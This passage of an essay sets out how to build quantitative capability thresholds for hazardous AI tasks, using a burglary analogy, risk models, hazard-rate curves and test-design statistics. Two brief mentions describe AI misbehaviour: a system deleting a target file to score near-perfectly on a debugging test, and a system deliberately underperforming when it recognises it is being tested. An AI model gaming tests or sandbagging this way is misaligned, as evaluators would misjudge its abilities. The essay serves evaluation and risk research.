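jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis. Forecasters forget that the probability of each stage should assume that the earlier ones succeeded, and a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he looked at first. They neglect other ways of reaching a stage, so they treat optional steps as required. And people tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages drives the product down almost regardless of the subject. The neglect of other ways is the mistake that matters most for a list of skills. It is the same as adding an unnecessary skill to a route, and it errs in the same direction, by making the danger look too small.

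Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. He had attacked jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and jefftk thought this conclusion went too far. In his estimate, jefftk had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, and he had considered another route, physical revival, and put it below 0.1%. He also pointed out that people who estimate how many potential customers will buy something routinely multiply the rates for each step, and that this works better than a single guess. This defence seems right, since breaking a task into stages is not a fallacy if the stages are necessary and the probabilities are conditional. But a business can check its rates against real customers, and few hazardous tasks allow a comparable check.

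Listing routes instead of stages can lead to the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post by TFD, points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many separate routes will make almost anything look likely. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a true probability of 2% each give a total of 20%, but if the analyst puts each at 5%, the total is 50%. TFD observes that people seldom do this sum openly and instead just call the case "disjunctive", leaving the impression that it must be strong. The routes may also overlap. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, gives four ways in which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans and notes that they are not mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice.

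An analyst who multiplies along each route and then combines the routes can make both mistakes at once. Suppose a burglary has one real route of six stages, and a burglar who has passed the earlier stages has an 80% chance of passing the next. The true chance of success is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, but a cautious analyst who puts every stage at 50% gets 1.6%. If the analyst then adds imaginary routes with the same figures and treats them all as independent, the total rises to about 15% with nine of them and about 38% with 29, so the estimate comes to depend more on how many routes the analyst lists than on the burglar's ability.

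## Adding probabilities and a tolerated level of risk

The calculations so far have treated a system as either reaching the level a route requires or falling short of it. That is enough to decide whether the system could do the task at all, but not to estimate how much harm it would cause, because a system with the required skills will still sometimes fail. To estimate harm, the analyst replaces each yes or no with a success rate, the probability that the system completes a step given that it has completed the earlier ones.

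### Long chains and second tries

Suppose a route has 20 steps and the system succeeds at each of them 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the route is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. To have a 50% chance, it would need to succeed at each step 96.6% of the time. A system can therefore be good at every step of a task and still usually fail to complete it. Raising its success rate at each step by less than seven percentage points can make it four times as likely to finish.

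Retries make the system much more likely to finish. If it can try each step a second time, both tries fail only 1% of the time, and its chance of finishing rises from 12% to 82% (0.99<sup>20</sup>). If it must start over after each failure, ten independent attempts give it about a 73% chance of finishing at least once. Retrying single steps works better and takes much less effort because the system keeps its progress.

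Some failures allow a retry, while others end the attempt. A burglar whose pick slips can try again, but one who sets off the alarm has to run. If half of all failures set off an alarm and the other half allow one more try, the success rate at each step is 0.9 + (0.05 × 0.9), or 94.5%, and the chance of finishing is only 32%. The alarm removes most of the benefit of retrying, so the analyst needs to know how likely the defenders are to notice a failure, as well as how many attempts the actor can make.

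The system also has to notice its own failures. A burglar who misspells a name on forged papers and doesn't see the mistake will discover it at the bank, too late to correct it. Recovering from errors is an integrating skill, and here it determines what share of its failures the system can retry.

A second try also helps less if the system is likely to make the same mistake again. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian about METR's tests, in which AI systems attempted the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, a system's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent runs would have agreed only about 60% of the time. Ten attempts at one vault will therefore usually have a lower chance of success than the 73% calculated above. In the extreme case, the system always opens 12% of vaults and never opens the rest. Ten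 attempts at one randomly chosen vault then have a 12% chance of success, but an actor who doesn't care which vault they rob can make one attempt at each of ten vaults and still have a 73% chance of opening at least one.

### Routes that fail together

Suppose a system has three routes to the vault and a 10% chance of success on each. If the routes are independent, its chance of succeeding on at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. If they are fully dependent, so that all three succeed or fail together, its chance is still 10%.

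Dependence between steps within a route has the opposite effect. Twenty independent steps at 90% each give a 12% chance of finishing, but if the same circumstances decided every step, the chance would be 90%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate the benefit of having several routes and underestimate the chance of finishing a long one. These errors have opposite signs, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

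A model's skills are likely to be correlated because they come from the same training and tend to improve together. They also draw on the same basic abilities, so a model that forgets its instructions will do so both when planning a break-in and when talking to the staff. A single false belief, such as one about which building the vault is in, can also make every route fail.

Some of this correlation comes only from the analyst's ignorance. Before any tests, an analyst who doesn't know whether a model is strong should expect it to do well on all the routes or badly on all of them. Testing each route reduces this uncertainty, but a false belief can still ruin all the routes in a particular attempt.

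Routes can also share a step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, advise calculating a shared step directly instead of combining the totals for the routes. Suppose the burglar has a 50% chance of planning the break-in properly, a 60% chance of picking the lock and a 50% chance of drilling through the door, and both methods use the same plan. If picking and drilling are independent, at least one of them opens the door 80% of the time, so the burglar gets into the vault 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the time. Combining the totals for the two routes, 30% and 25%, would give 1 − (0.7 × 0.75), or 47.5%, which is too high because a bad plan makes both routes fail.

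In this example, being able to both pick locks and drill raises a burglar's chance of success from 30% to 40%, because the second method is a backup if the first fails. This combination was left out of the minimal sets because a burglar needs only one of the two skills. Minimal sets are still the right way to find out who could do the task, but estimating how often someone would succeed requires considering all their skills.

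### Slips and guesses

Psychologists who design educational tests have a statistical model for questions that can be answered by several routes. It extends the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), in which each question requires certain skills and a student either has or lacks each one. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which applies such models to a physics test, explains that the slip parameter *s* is the probability that a student with all the required skills gets the question wrong. The guess parameter *g* is the probability that a student who lacks at least one of them gets it right.

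The basic DINA model joins the skills by "and". *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) also describes DINO, a version that joins them by "or". Modeling a task with several routes requires both "and" and "or". In 2008, Jimmy de la Torre and Jeffrey Douglas published a multiple-strategy DINA model and applied it to children's subtraction of fractions. A child can subtract 2⅔ from 4⅓ by turning both numbers into thirds (13/3 − 8/3) or by borrowing one from the 4 and subtracting the whole numbers and fractions separately. These strategies require different skills, so each has its own list of skills.

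For each strategy, the model sets an indicator to 1 if the child has every skill on the list and to 0 otherwise. It then takes the highest of these indicators, *η*, which is 1 if the child can use at least one strategy. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = (1 − *s*)<sup>*η*</sup> *g*<sup>1 − *η*</sup>

The probability of success is 1 − *s* for a child with a complete strategy and *g* for a child without one. In the vault example, the lists are the minimal sufficient sets of skills. If *s* is 20% and *g* is 5%, a burglar with a complete set gets in 80% of the time, and any other burglar gets in 5% of the time.

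A guess in an exam is usually luck, but if someone succeeds at a burglary without any complete set of skills, the analyst may have missed a route. A high slip rate suggests that the task requires something the lists leave out, perhaps the ability to combine the listed skills. Even a small guess rate matters when the actor can make many attempts.

The model is too simple in some ways. For example, it uses the same slip rate for every strategy, so a burglar with two complete sets does no better than a burglar with one. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) describes G-DINA, a generalisation of the basic model in which each skill and combination of skills can have its own effect on the probability of success. But richer models need more data. De la Torre and Douglas had answers from hundreds of children, whereas there are far fewer frontier models, and many of them are closely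 related. For now, thinking in terms of slips and guesses is probably more useful to a threshold-setter than the model's estimates would be.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

If tasks consist of many small steps that each have the same chance of failure, success rates should fall exponentially as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute is the same however far the agent has got. Ord measured these minutes by how long a human would take to do the task. Under this model, a system that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks will succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its success rate will reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

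This simple curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, about as well as METR's more complicated one. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model tested, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% success rate at about 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consisted of many subtasks, that failing any one of them could fail the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% task lengths were four to six times shorter than their 50% lengths, while a constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter.

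In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, has a parameter *k* that is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The estimated *k* was below 1 for every AI system, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

This changes the predictions for long tasks, which matter most when assessing hazardous tasks. If a system succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a constant hazard predicts that it will succeed at 3% of five-hour tasks, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 predicts 16%. If society could tolerate a success rate of up to 10%, the system would be below the threshold under the constant hazard and above it under the Weibull curve. Ord also points out that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well but give estimates that differ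 by a factor of 20 for the length of task a system can complete 99% of the time.

It is still uncertain whether the hazard falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. Overall, it fails in 30% of attempts in the first hour, in 24% of the attempts that reach the second hour, and in 19% of those that reach the third. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task, because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early, so a growing share of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao shows that no curve of this kind, however accurately measured, can rule out a constant or even a rising hazard.

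Zhao uses repeated runs to get around the problem. If the hazard is constant, two runs at a one-hour task offer as many chances to fail as one run at an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard falls during a task, both short runs should succeed less often than the long one, because each includes a risky first hour. In METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier release, the results pointed to a rising hazard, but in the later release, whether they did depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

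These results assume that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length and that runs of the same task are independent, and the data cannot confirm either assumption. A rising hazard might also mean only that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a human needs. Ord's original model is still a convenient first approximation, but a threshold should not depend on it. A curve averaged over many tasks may also be a poor guide to one hazardous task, which could be much easier or harder than others of its length.

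### From a tolerated loss to a success rate

A risk threshold can now supply the missing number, which is how often a system may succeed before it counts as too capable. Suppose burglars make 50 attempts a year with the system's help, each success does $20 million of harm, and society tolerates an expected loss of $100 million a year. If *p* is the success rate, then

50 × *p* × $20 million ≤ $100 million

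so *p* may not exceed 10%. On a route with 20 equally difficult steps and no retries, this corresponds to 89.1% per step. Changing the assumptions changes both figures:

| Attempts a year | Harm per success | Highest tolerable success rate | Equivalent rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $20 million | 10% | 89.1% |
| 100 | $20 million | 5% | 86.1% |
| 50 | $200 million | 1% | 79.4% |
| 500 | $200 million | 0.1% | 70.8% |

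Multiplying both the number of attempts and the harm per success by ten makes the threat a hundred times worse, but lowers the limit on the success rate per step only from 89.1% to 70.8%. An analyst with a rough idea of the threat can therefore still draw useful conclusions about the skills. The same arithmetic makes a system's risk hard to infer from its success at single steps. A system that succeeds 91.1% of the time at each step, two points above the 89.1% limit, completes the route more than 15% of the time instead of 10%.

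The 10% limit applies to all routes combined. An actor who must commit to one route will choose the best, so each route may have a success rate of up to 10%. If the actor can try three independent routes in the same attempt, the combined success rate exceeds 10% when each route succeeds more than about 3.5% of the time. To distinguish these cases, Murray and colleagues use a "choice" gate in the risk model when taking one route rules out the others, for instance because an attacker would risk exposure by trying more than one.

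The calculation also limits only the average loss. With 50 independent attempts at a 10% success rate, burglars will succeed more than five times, and the loss will exceed $100 million, in about 38% of years. A society that wanted no more than a 5% chance of such a year would have to lower the limit on the success rate to about 5%. Averages are even less reassuring if the harm from one success varies widely and a single very bad case could outweigh all the others.

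The tolerated loss also needs a baseline. Burglars who succeed 4% of the time without AI already cause an expected loss of $40 million. If the $100 million means total harm, the limit on their success rate stays at 10%, but if it means only the harm the system adds, the limit rises to 14%.

Finally, the number of attempts may depend on the success rate, since easier burglaries attract more burglars. If a system doubles the success rate from 10% to 20% and the number of attempts also doubles, the expected loss rises from $100 million to $400 million. An analyst who assumes there will still be 50 attempts will estimate only $200 million.

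### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues, mostly from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describe a method for estimating the numbers in such a calculation. They first choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity, their categories give 560 possible combinations. They narrow these down by removing implausible ones and favouring those that are common or that AI seems likely to help. For each scenario they estimate the number of actors, the attempts each actor makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the harm from a success. They estimate these first without AI, using past incidents and other statistics, and then with it.

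To estimate the effect of AI, they link each quantity to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. The experts estimate how likely a particular criminal group with access to that model would be to complete a step. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer repeatedly draws values from distributions based on their estimates and calculates the harm each time, producing a range of possible losses.

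One risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from experts who understand both AI and the threat, and such experts are rare. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its answers were consistent when they swapped one benchmark for another. On the same risk model, its estimates of how much AI would help attackers were lower than the human experts' estimates, and the consistency of its answers does not show which estimates were more accurate.

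The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks. Human experts made the estimates for one scenario, and the researchers experimented with using language models to produce estimates at scale. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack. In some scenarios it made attackers more capable, while in others it let them work faster or brought in people who could not have attacked before. A threshold based only on a test of skill would therefore miss an increase in the number of attempts.

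*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Krystal Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley, starts from a threshold instead of a particular attack. It proposes breaking the threshold into measurable variables and joining them in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. The variables might include the quality of the malicious code a model writes and the strength of the target's defences. Test results, incident reports and expert opinion supply the starting probabilities, and new evidence about one variable updates the rest. Estimates from more confident experts get more weight, as if those experts had seen more data.

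A network can represent the correlation between routes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is strong. If it is strong, each of three routes independently has a 50% chance of success. If it is weak, all three fail. Each route then has an overall probability of 10%, as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>), or 17.5%. This is between the 10% for fully dependent routes and the 27% for independent ones. If a test then shows that the model is strong, the estimate rises to 87.5%.

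The two approaches overlap, since Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates. But they mostly treat alternative routes as independent, and they do not model the connection between the success rate and the number of actors. They also omit the "leak" term that such networks normally include for unlisted causes, which amounts to assuming that they have missed no routes. They acknowledge these simplifications, along with a bias towards familiar attacks and a tendency to underestimate the risk when rare cases cause most of the harm.

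The Berkeley proposal allows for more complicated relationships but needs more information. If a variable depends on ten others, each either high or low, the analyst must supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations or simplify. A standard network also cannot include a loop, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. The proposal illustrates the method with phishing but does not set a definitive threshold. It is less developed than the scenario method for producing numbers, but its account of how the numbers should depend on one another seems more realistic.

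### How much to trust the result

Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* disagreed about how much detail a risk model should include. According to the paper, most current models assume that their quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. But a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a chain of 20 steps has 190. If the analyst has to guess each correlation, the guesses may add more error than they remove. Some participants therefore preferred simpler models, and warned that detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

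For a capability threshold, it seems reasonable to calculate the risk first as if the routes and steps were independent, and then as if they were wholly dependent. If the system stays below the limit in both cases, the correlations probably don't affect the decision. If it stays below in only one, the analyst should look for the shared skills and circumstances responsible for the difference, and add only those to the model.

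Checking the finished model is harder. An insurer can compare its flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that concern AI developers have not happened, and the point of the model is to prevent them. As a modest check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer read the estimates carefully and could recognise bad ones, but the other nine could still be wrong, since the reviewer and the researchers might share the same mistakes.

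The workshop paper suggests several partial checks, such as changing one assumption at a time to see whether the result changes much, or validating parts of the model separately. It also recommends building several models with different assumptions. If their estimates of the total loss differ but the same safeguard reduces it most in every model, they can still guide the choice of safeguard. Matching rankings are not enough to set a threshold, because two models that rank everything identically could still put the limit at 2% and 20%.

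These problems give developers some reason to state thresholds in words. A limit of 10% is based on guesses about how many people will attack and how much harm they will do, so it is less precise than it sounds. A company that wanted to release a model could double the success rate it allows by halving its estimate of the number of attempts, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. Touzet and colleagues favour quantitative modelling but accept that it is not always feasible or appropriate. They mention the UK's National Risk Register, which compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks by placing them in broad categories of likelihood and impact. Some people would also refuse to tolerate any amount of the worst harms. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons instead of setting an acceptable number of deaths from them.

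Words can be as easy to manipulate as numbers, though. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises terms such as "meaningful" and "significant" because a company can change what it means by them as its models improve. An estimate of 50 attacks a year may be wrong, but critics can see it and argue for a different one.

A sensible compromise is to use the calculation to choose a threshold and then describe it in terms that testers can observe. For example, a system could reach the vault threshold if it gets an ordinary burglar into this kind of vault at least once in ten attempts. The developer would also publish the assumptions behind "once in ten", so that if the number of burglars doubled, anyone could see that the threshold should fall to once in twenty.

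## Testing the skills and setting the pass marks

Nobody can check a threshold such as "once in ten attempts" on a real vault, so testers have to check it skill by skill. An entry like "lock-picking 4" in a requirement profile needs a proxy task that testers can safely set, and a pass mark, which is the score that counts as level 4. For lock-picking, they might bolt ten locks of the vault's grade to a workbench and have an ordinary person try to open them with the system's advice. The pass mark might be two locks out of ten, with an hour for each.

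The one-hour limit matters as much as the number of locks. If the task specification gives the burglar a whole weekend, a system that needs three hours per lock is good enough for the burglary but fails the test. The time limit, the tools, the number of tries and the helper's experience should all come from the specification.

### Ruling out and ruling in

The easiest proxy to run is a written quiz. Suppose 95% of systems that can guide someone through opening the vault's lock would pass a quiz about locks, but so would 60% of systems that can't. An analyst who initially gives a system a 50% chance of having the skill should lower this to about 11% if it fails the quiz, but raise it only to about 61% if it passes. The quiz is a rule-out test, because failing it is good evidence that the system lacks the skill.

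The workbench is better for ruling a capability in. If half of the capable systems and 1% of the incapable ones would pass there, a pass raises the analyst's estimate of the probability that a system is capable from 50% to 98%, while a failure lowers it only to 34%.

Passing a quiz is weak evidence that a model has a skill, because there are many ways to get an answer right. Gekker and colleagues point out that a correct answer on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, earns the same score whether the model guessed, eliminated the wrong answers or understood the subject. Even a model that understands how locks work may not be able to tell a beginner what to do when the pick slips.

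Failing a quiz can rule out a skill only if the skill requires the knowledge tested and the system has to supply that knowledge itself. A model without internet access may fail questions whose answers a burglar could look up in a minute, so testers should give the system whatever reference material the actor would have.

A pass on a practical task can also mislead. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test that scored a system on whether its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, produced no output, and got a nearly perfect score. They recommend working out beforehand every kind of output that would pass, to make sure none is easier to produce than the intended solution.

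### Reading a level off a curve

Irregular has a simple method for turning many test results into one level for an AI system. Testers prepare several distinct tests at each difficulty and run each test several times, because AI systems perform inconsistently. They then plot the success rate against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops over a middle range of difficulty and ends near zero. The system's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10% in Irregular's example.

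Suppose a system has these results on locks:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 90% | 40% | 12% | 0% |

The curve crosses 10% just beyond level 4, so the system has a lock-picking level of 4 and meets the lock-picking part of the vault's profile. The curve crosses 50% between levels 2 and 3, so if the testers had chosen that rate, the same system would have a lock-picking level of 2. The choice of rate therefore matters as much as the tests, and it has to come from the threat model.

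If the actor can make *n* independent attempts and the chance of at least one success must stay below 10%, the success rate for a single attempt must stay below 1 − 0.9<sup>1/*n*</sup>. That limit is 10% for one attempt, about 1% for ten and about 0.1% for a hundred. But attempts at the same lock are rarely independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The successes behind the 12% at level 4 may likewise all come from one make of lock, so testers should keep the results for each test as well as the average.

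Some skills need a much higher success rate. In its 2024 protocol, METR considered whether a 10% success rate was already dangerous. It reasoned that its tasks were mostly routine, and that a system succeeding at them only 10% of the time was extremely unlikely to complete anything that required dozens of them in a row. For a task where one success is enough, METR suggested giving the system about ten times the resources and letting it divide them between parallel attempts, retries or one big attempt. A requirement profile may therefore need different rates for different skills. If a burglar uses planning at each of 20 steps but picks only one lock, testers might read the planning level off its curve at a success rate of about 90%, and the lock-picking level at 10% or less.

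The method also depends on a sound scale of difficulty. Testers often measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human, but Gekker and colleagues note that some codebreaking challenges take hours only because a computer has to try every key. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a system than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

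### Where to put the mark

Developers often set a pass mark by comparing the system with people. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural mark for ruling out risk. If novices using a model do well below expert level on the key technical tasks, the bottleneck probably remains. This assumes that nobody below expert level could do serious harm. Suppose a professional locksmith can open nine of the ten locks on the workbench, but opening two is enough for the burglary. A developer who set the mark at nine would clear a system that opens five. A lower mark is what novices can do without the system. If the system doesn't improve on that, it gives them no help, but even if it does, they may still lack the skill to cause harm.

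Human baselines also have errors. The results depend on how much time people had, whether they could look things up, how skilled they were and what they were paid for succeeding. METR usually averages the times of the people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that also accounting for failed human attempts raised models' estimated time horizons by 28–47%.

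Where no suitable baseline exists, judges can estimate one. Many licensing boards use a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough and estimates the probability that this person would get each item right. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each item. Suppose judges who know locks imagine a burglar who can barely manage the vault, and on average put this burglar's chances on each of five test locks at 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 20%. These add up to 3.0, so the pass mark is three locks.

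The method bases the pass mark on the borderline candidate's average score, so that candidate will often miss it. If the five locks are independent, the imagined burglar opens fewer than three of them 29% of the time. A licensing board may be able to accept this because a good candidate can retake the exam, but a developer would clear nearly three in ten systems that are just capable enough to be dangerous. Lowering the mark to two locks reduces that share to about 5%. Judges may also imagine the wrong kind of candidate. A person who can open the hardest lock can nearly always open the easiest, but AI systems are less consistent.

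Testers can also measure uplift directly by giving the system to one group of novices, giving another group only the internet, and comparing their results. Of the methods, this comes closest to measuring what the system adds, but the result has to be stated carefully. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes what appears to be CSIS's result on laboratory protocols as almost five times the likelihood of success, but that result was 4.7 times the *odds*. The two can be very different. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is less than three times as many. A pass mark based on uplift should therefore give the success rates of both groups.

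Uplift trials are too expensive to repeat for every model, and they remove some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using realistic trials to calibrate cheaper tests. For example, if a system opened four of ten locks on the workbench and gave novices a dangerous amount of help in a trial, a developer could use four locks as a provisional pass mark for later systems. Judges' estimates are probably best kept for skills that nobody can safely test in a trial.

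### Combining the scores

Examiners have three basic rules for combining scores, and each assumes something different about the task:

| Rule | A system counts as able if | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | It reaches the mark on every test | The task requires everything tested |
| Compensatory | Its total or average reaches the mark | A surplus on one test makes up for a shortfall on another |
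| Disjunctive | It reaches the mark on at least one test | Any one of the abilities is enough |

The vault threshold is met when every skill required for at least one route reaches its pass mark. A compensatory rule, which lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, is right only where experts have confirmed that the skills trade off this way.

When several tests measure the same skill, the best rule for combining their results depends on which mistake the developer most wants to avoid. Suppose a capable system fails each of three tests by accident 10% of the time, and an incapable one passes each by accident 5% of the time. If the accidents are independent, a rule that requires all three passes will miss 27% of capable systems but almost never flag an incapable one. A rule that requires only one pass will miss 0.1% of capable systems and flag 14% of incapable ones. A developer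 that wants to rule out the skill should therefore treat a single pass as a sign that the system has it, and then investigate how the system passed.

METR chose a compensatory rule for its 2024 protocol, averaging results across tasks. It argued that using only the best result is much noisier and can mislead badly if the model has memorised one of the tasks. This is a good reason to average when tracking progress over time, but a weaker one when trying to rule out a skill, because an average can hide a single success that matters.

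### How many failures are enough

If a system fails 30 independent trials in a row, its true success rate may be as high as 9.5%. A system with that rate would fail all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05), so 9.5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit, giving 10% here. To rule out a rate of 1%, testers need 299 trials without a success, and to rule out 0.1% they need 2,995. The low pass marks that suit an actor with many attempts therefore take many trials to test.

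Testers who want to rule out a 10% success rate need 29 trials if the system never succeeds, but 46 if it succeeds once. They should count different tasks rather than repeated runs. If a system always passes or always fails a given task, running ten tasks three times each gives only ten independent results, and if all ten are failures, the success rate could still be as high as 26%.

Under METR's protocol, testers repeat the whole set of tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. The protocol also calls for a statistical correction, since repeated checks make a misleading result more likely. For example, a system with a true success rate of 10% will fail 29 trials in a row about 5% of the time. If the developer may run up to three such batches and report the first with no successes, it will clear this system about 13% of the time.

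Errors also accumulate when a safety claim depends on several missing skills. If 5% of findings that a skill is missing are wrong, a claim that depends on three such findings may be wrong up to 15% of the time. The rate may be lower because the errors may coincide, and because a safety claim that wrongly assumes the system cannot pick locks still holds if the system really cannot plan.

The share of cleared systems that actually have a skill depends on how common the skill is, as well as on the test's error rate. Suppose a test misses 5% of the systems that have the skill and correctly clears all those that lack it. If half of the systems tested have the skill, about 5% of the cleared systems have it too. If 90% of the systems tested have it, the share rises to 31%. A claim that a skill is absent therefore needs stronger evidence as AI systems improve and more of them have the skill.

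METR considered 95% confidence adequate for its protocol because most of the uncertainty was about whether the threshold was in the right place. The same is probably true of most thresholds today. Running 3,000 trials of a skill would be a poor use of money if nobody had checked whether the task requires that skill.

### Which blocking set to test first

To argue that a system cannot burgle the vault, testers can use any of the four blocking sets, and the smallest isn't necessarily the best place to start. Suppose the testers expect the following:

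| Skill | Days of testing | Chance that the tests will clear the system |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 | 20% |
| Lock-picking | 2 | 90% |
| Drilling | 2 | 80% |
| Persuasion | 6 | 50% |
| Forgery | 1 | 70% |

If these chances are independent, the chance of clearing both planning and forgery is only 14%, because a capable system can probably plan. The chance of clearing lock-picking, drilling and forgery is 50%, even though that set contains more skills.

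The order of testing within a set also matters, because testers can stop as soon as they find that the system has one of the skills. Let *c* be the cost of testing a skill and *q* the chance that the test shows the system lacks it. Testing A before B has an expected cost of *c*<sub>A</sub> + *q*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>, and testing B before A has an expected cost of *c*<sub>B</sub> + *q*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub>. Testing A first costs less when *c*<sub>A</sub>/(1 − *q*<sub>A</sub>) is less than *c*<sub>B</sub>/(1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>). The testers should therefore start with forgery, whose ratio is 3.3, followed by drilling (10) and lock-picking (20).

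In that order, testing the set of three takes 3.5 days on average. Its chance of success is 50%, so each successful argument takes roughly 7 days of testing. The set of planning and forgery takes 8 days on average, or roughly 57 per successful argument. If the system turns out to be able to forge papers, the testers can switch to persuasion, because lacking that skill would close the same route.

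A larger set of skills gives errors more chances to accumulate, so each skill needs more trials. Testers may also prefer skills they can test convincingly, and skills in which the system falls far short, since the next model is less likely to close a large gap.

### What can spoil a verdict

A system may score low only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Elicitation is the effort to do so, through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, because a model may refuse a task it can do. It also recommends matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could manage. In 2024, METR judged elicitation by whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the results. It regarded a month of work without large gains as moderately good evidence that others would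 not easily do much better, though the team might have missed an effective technique.

The computation budget can make a large difference to a model's score. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured progress on cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. In its simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably improve with more. The low limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do, so scores measured under it should not serve as a rule-out test.

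Contaminated tests make a system look more capable than it is. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a command and its correct result, a hidden piece of text, without running the command. The challenge had evidently been in its training data. New tests avoid this problem, but they can quickly become too easy. With no limit on tokens, success rates on AISI's narrower cyber tests were too high for it to calculate time horizons. A saturated test can't show whether a system is slightly or far above the pass mark.

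A system may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, in which case its failure is no evidence of inability.

Some proxies require a skill that the real task does not. If the workbench test makes the system fill in a form after each lock, a system that is bad at forms will fail and seem safe. METR's remedy is to have someone read the record of each run that scored below the maximum and work out why. If the failures have nothing to do with locks, the testers need to fix the test and run it again.

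### How much margin to leave

Even a sound test result applies only to the system tested and the elicitation methods available at the time, so the developer needs a safety buffer. If preparing safeguards takes *t* months and the length of tasks that systems can complete doubles every *d* months, the developer should set the pass mark at the dangerous task length divided by 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>.

Recent estimates of *d* differ considerably. In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time for software tasks at 131 days since 2023, or 89 days since 2024. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the doubling time for cyber tasks had been 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Suppose a hazardous task requires a system that can complete 40-hour tasks, and the developer needs six months:

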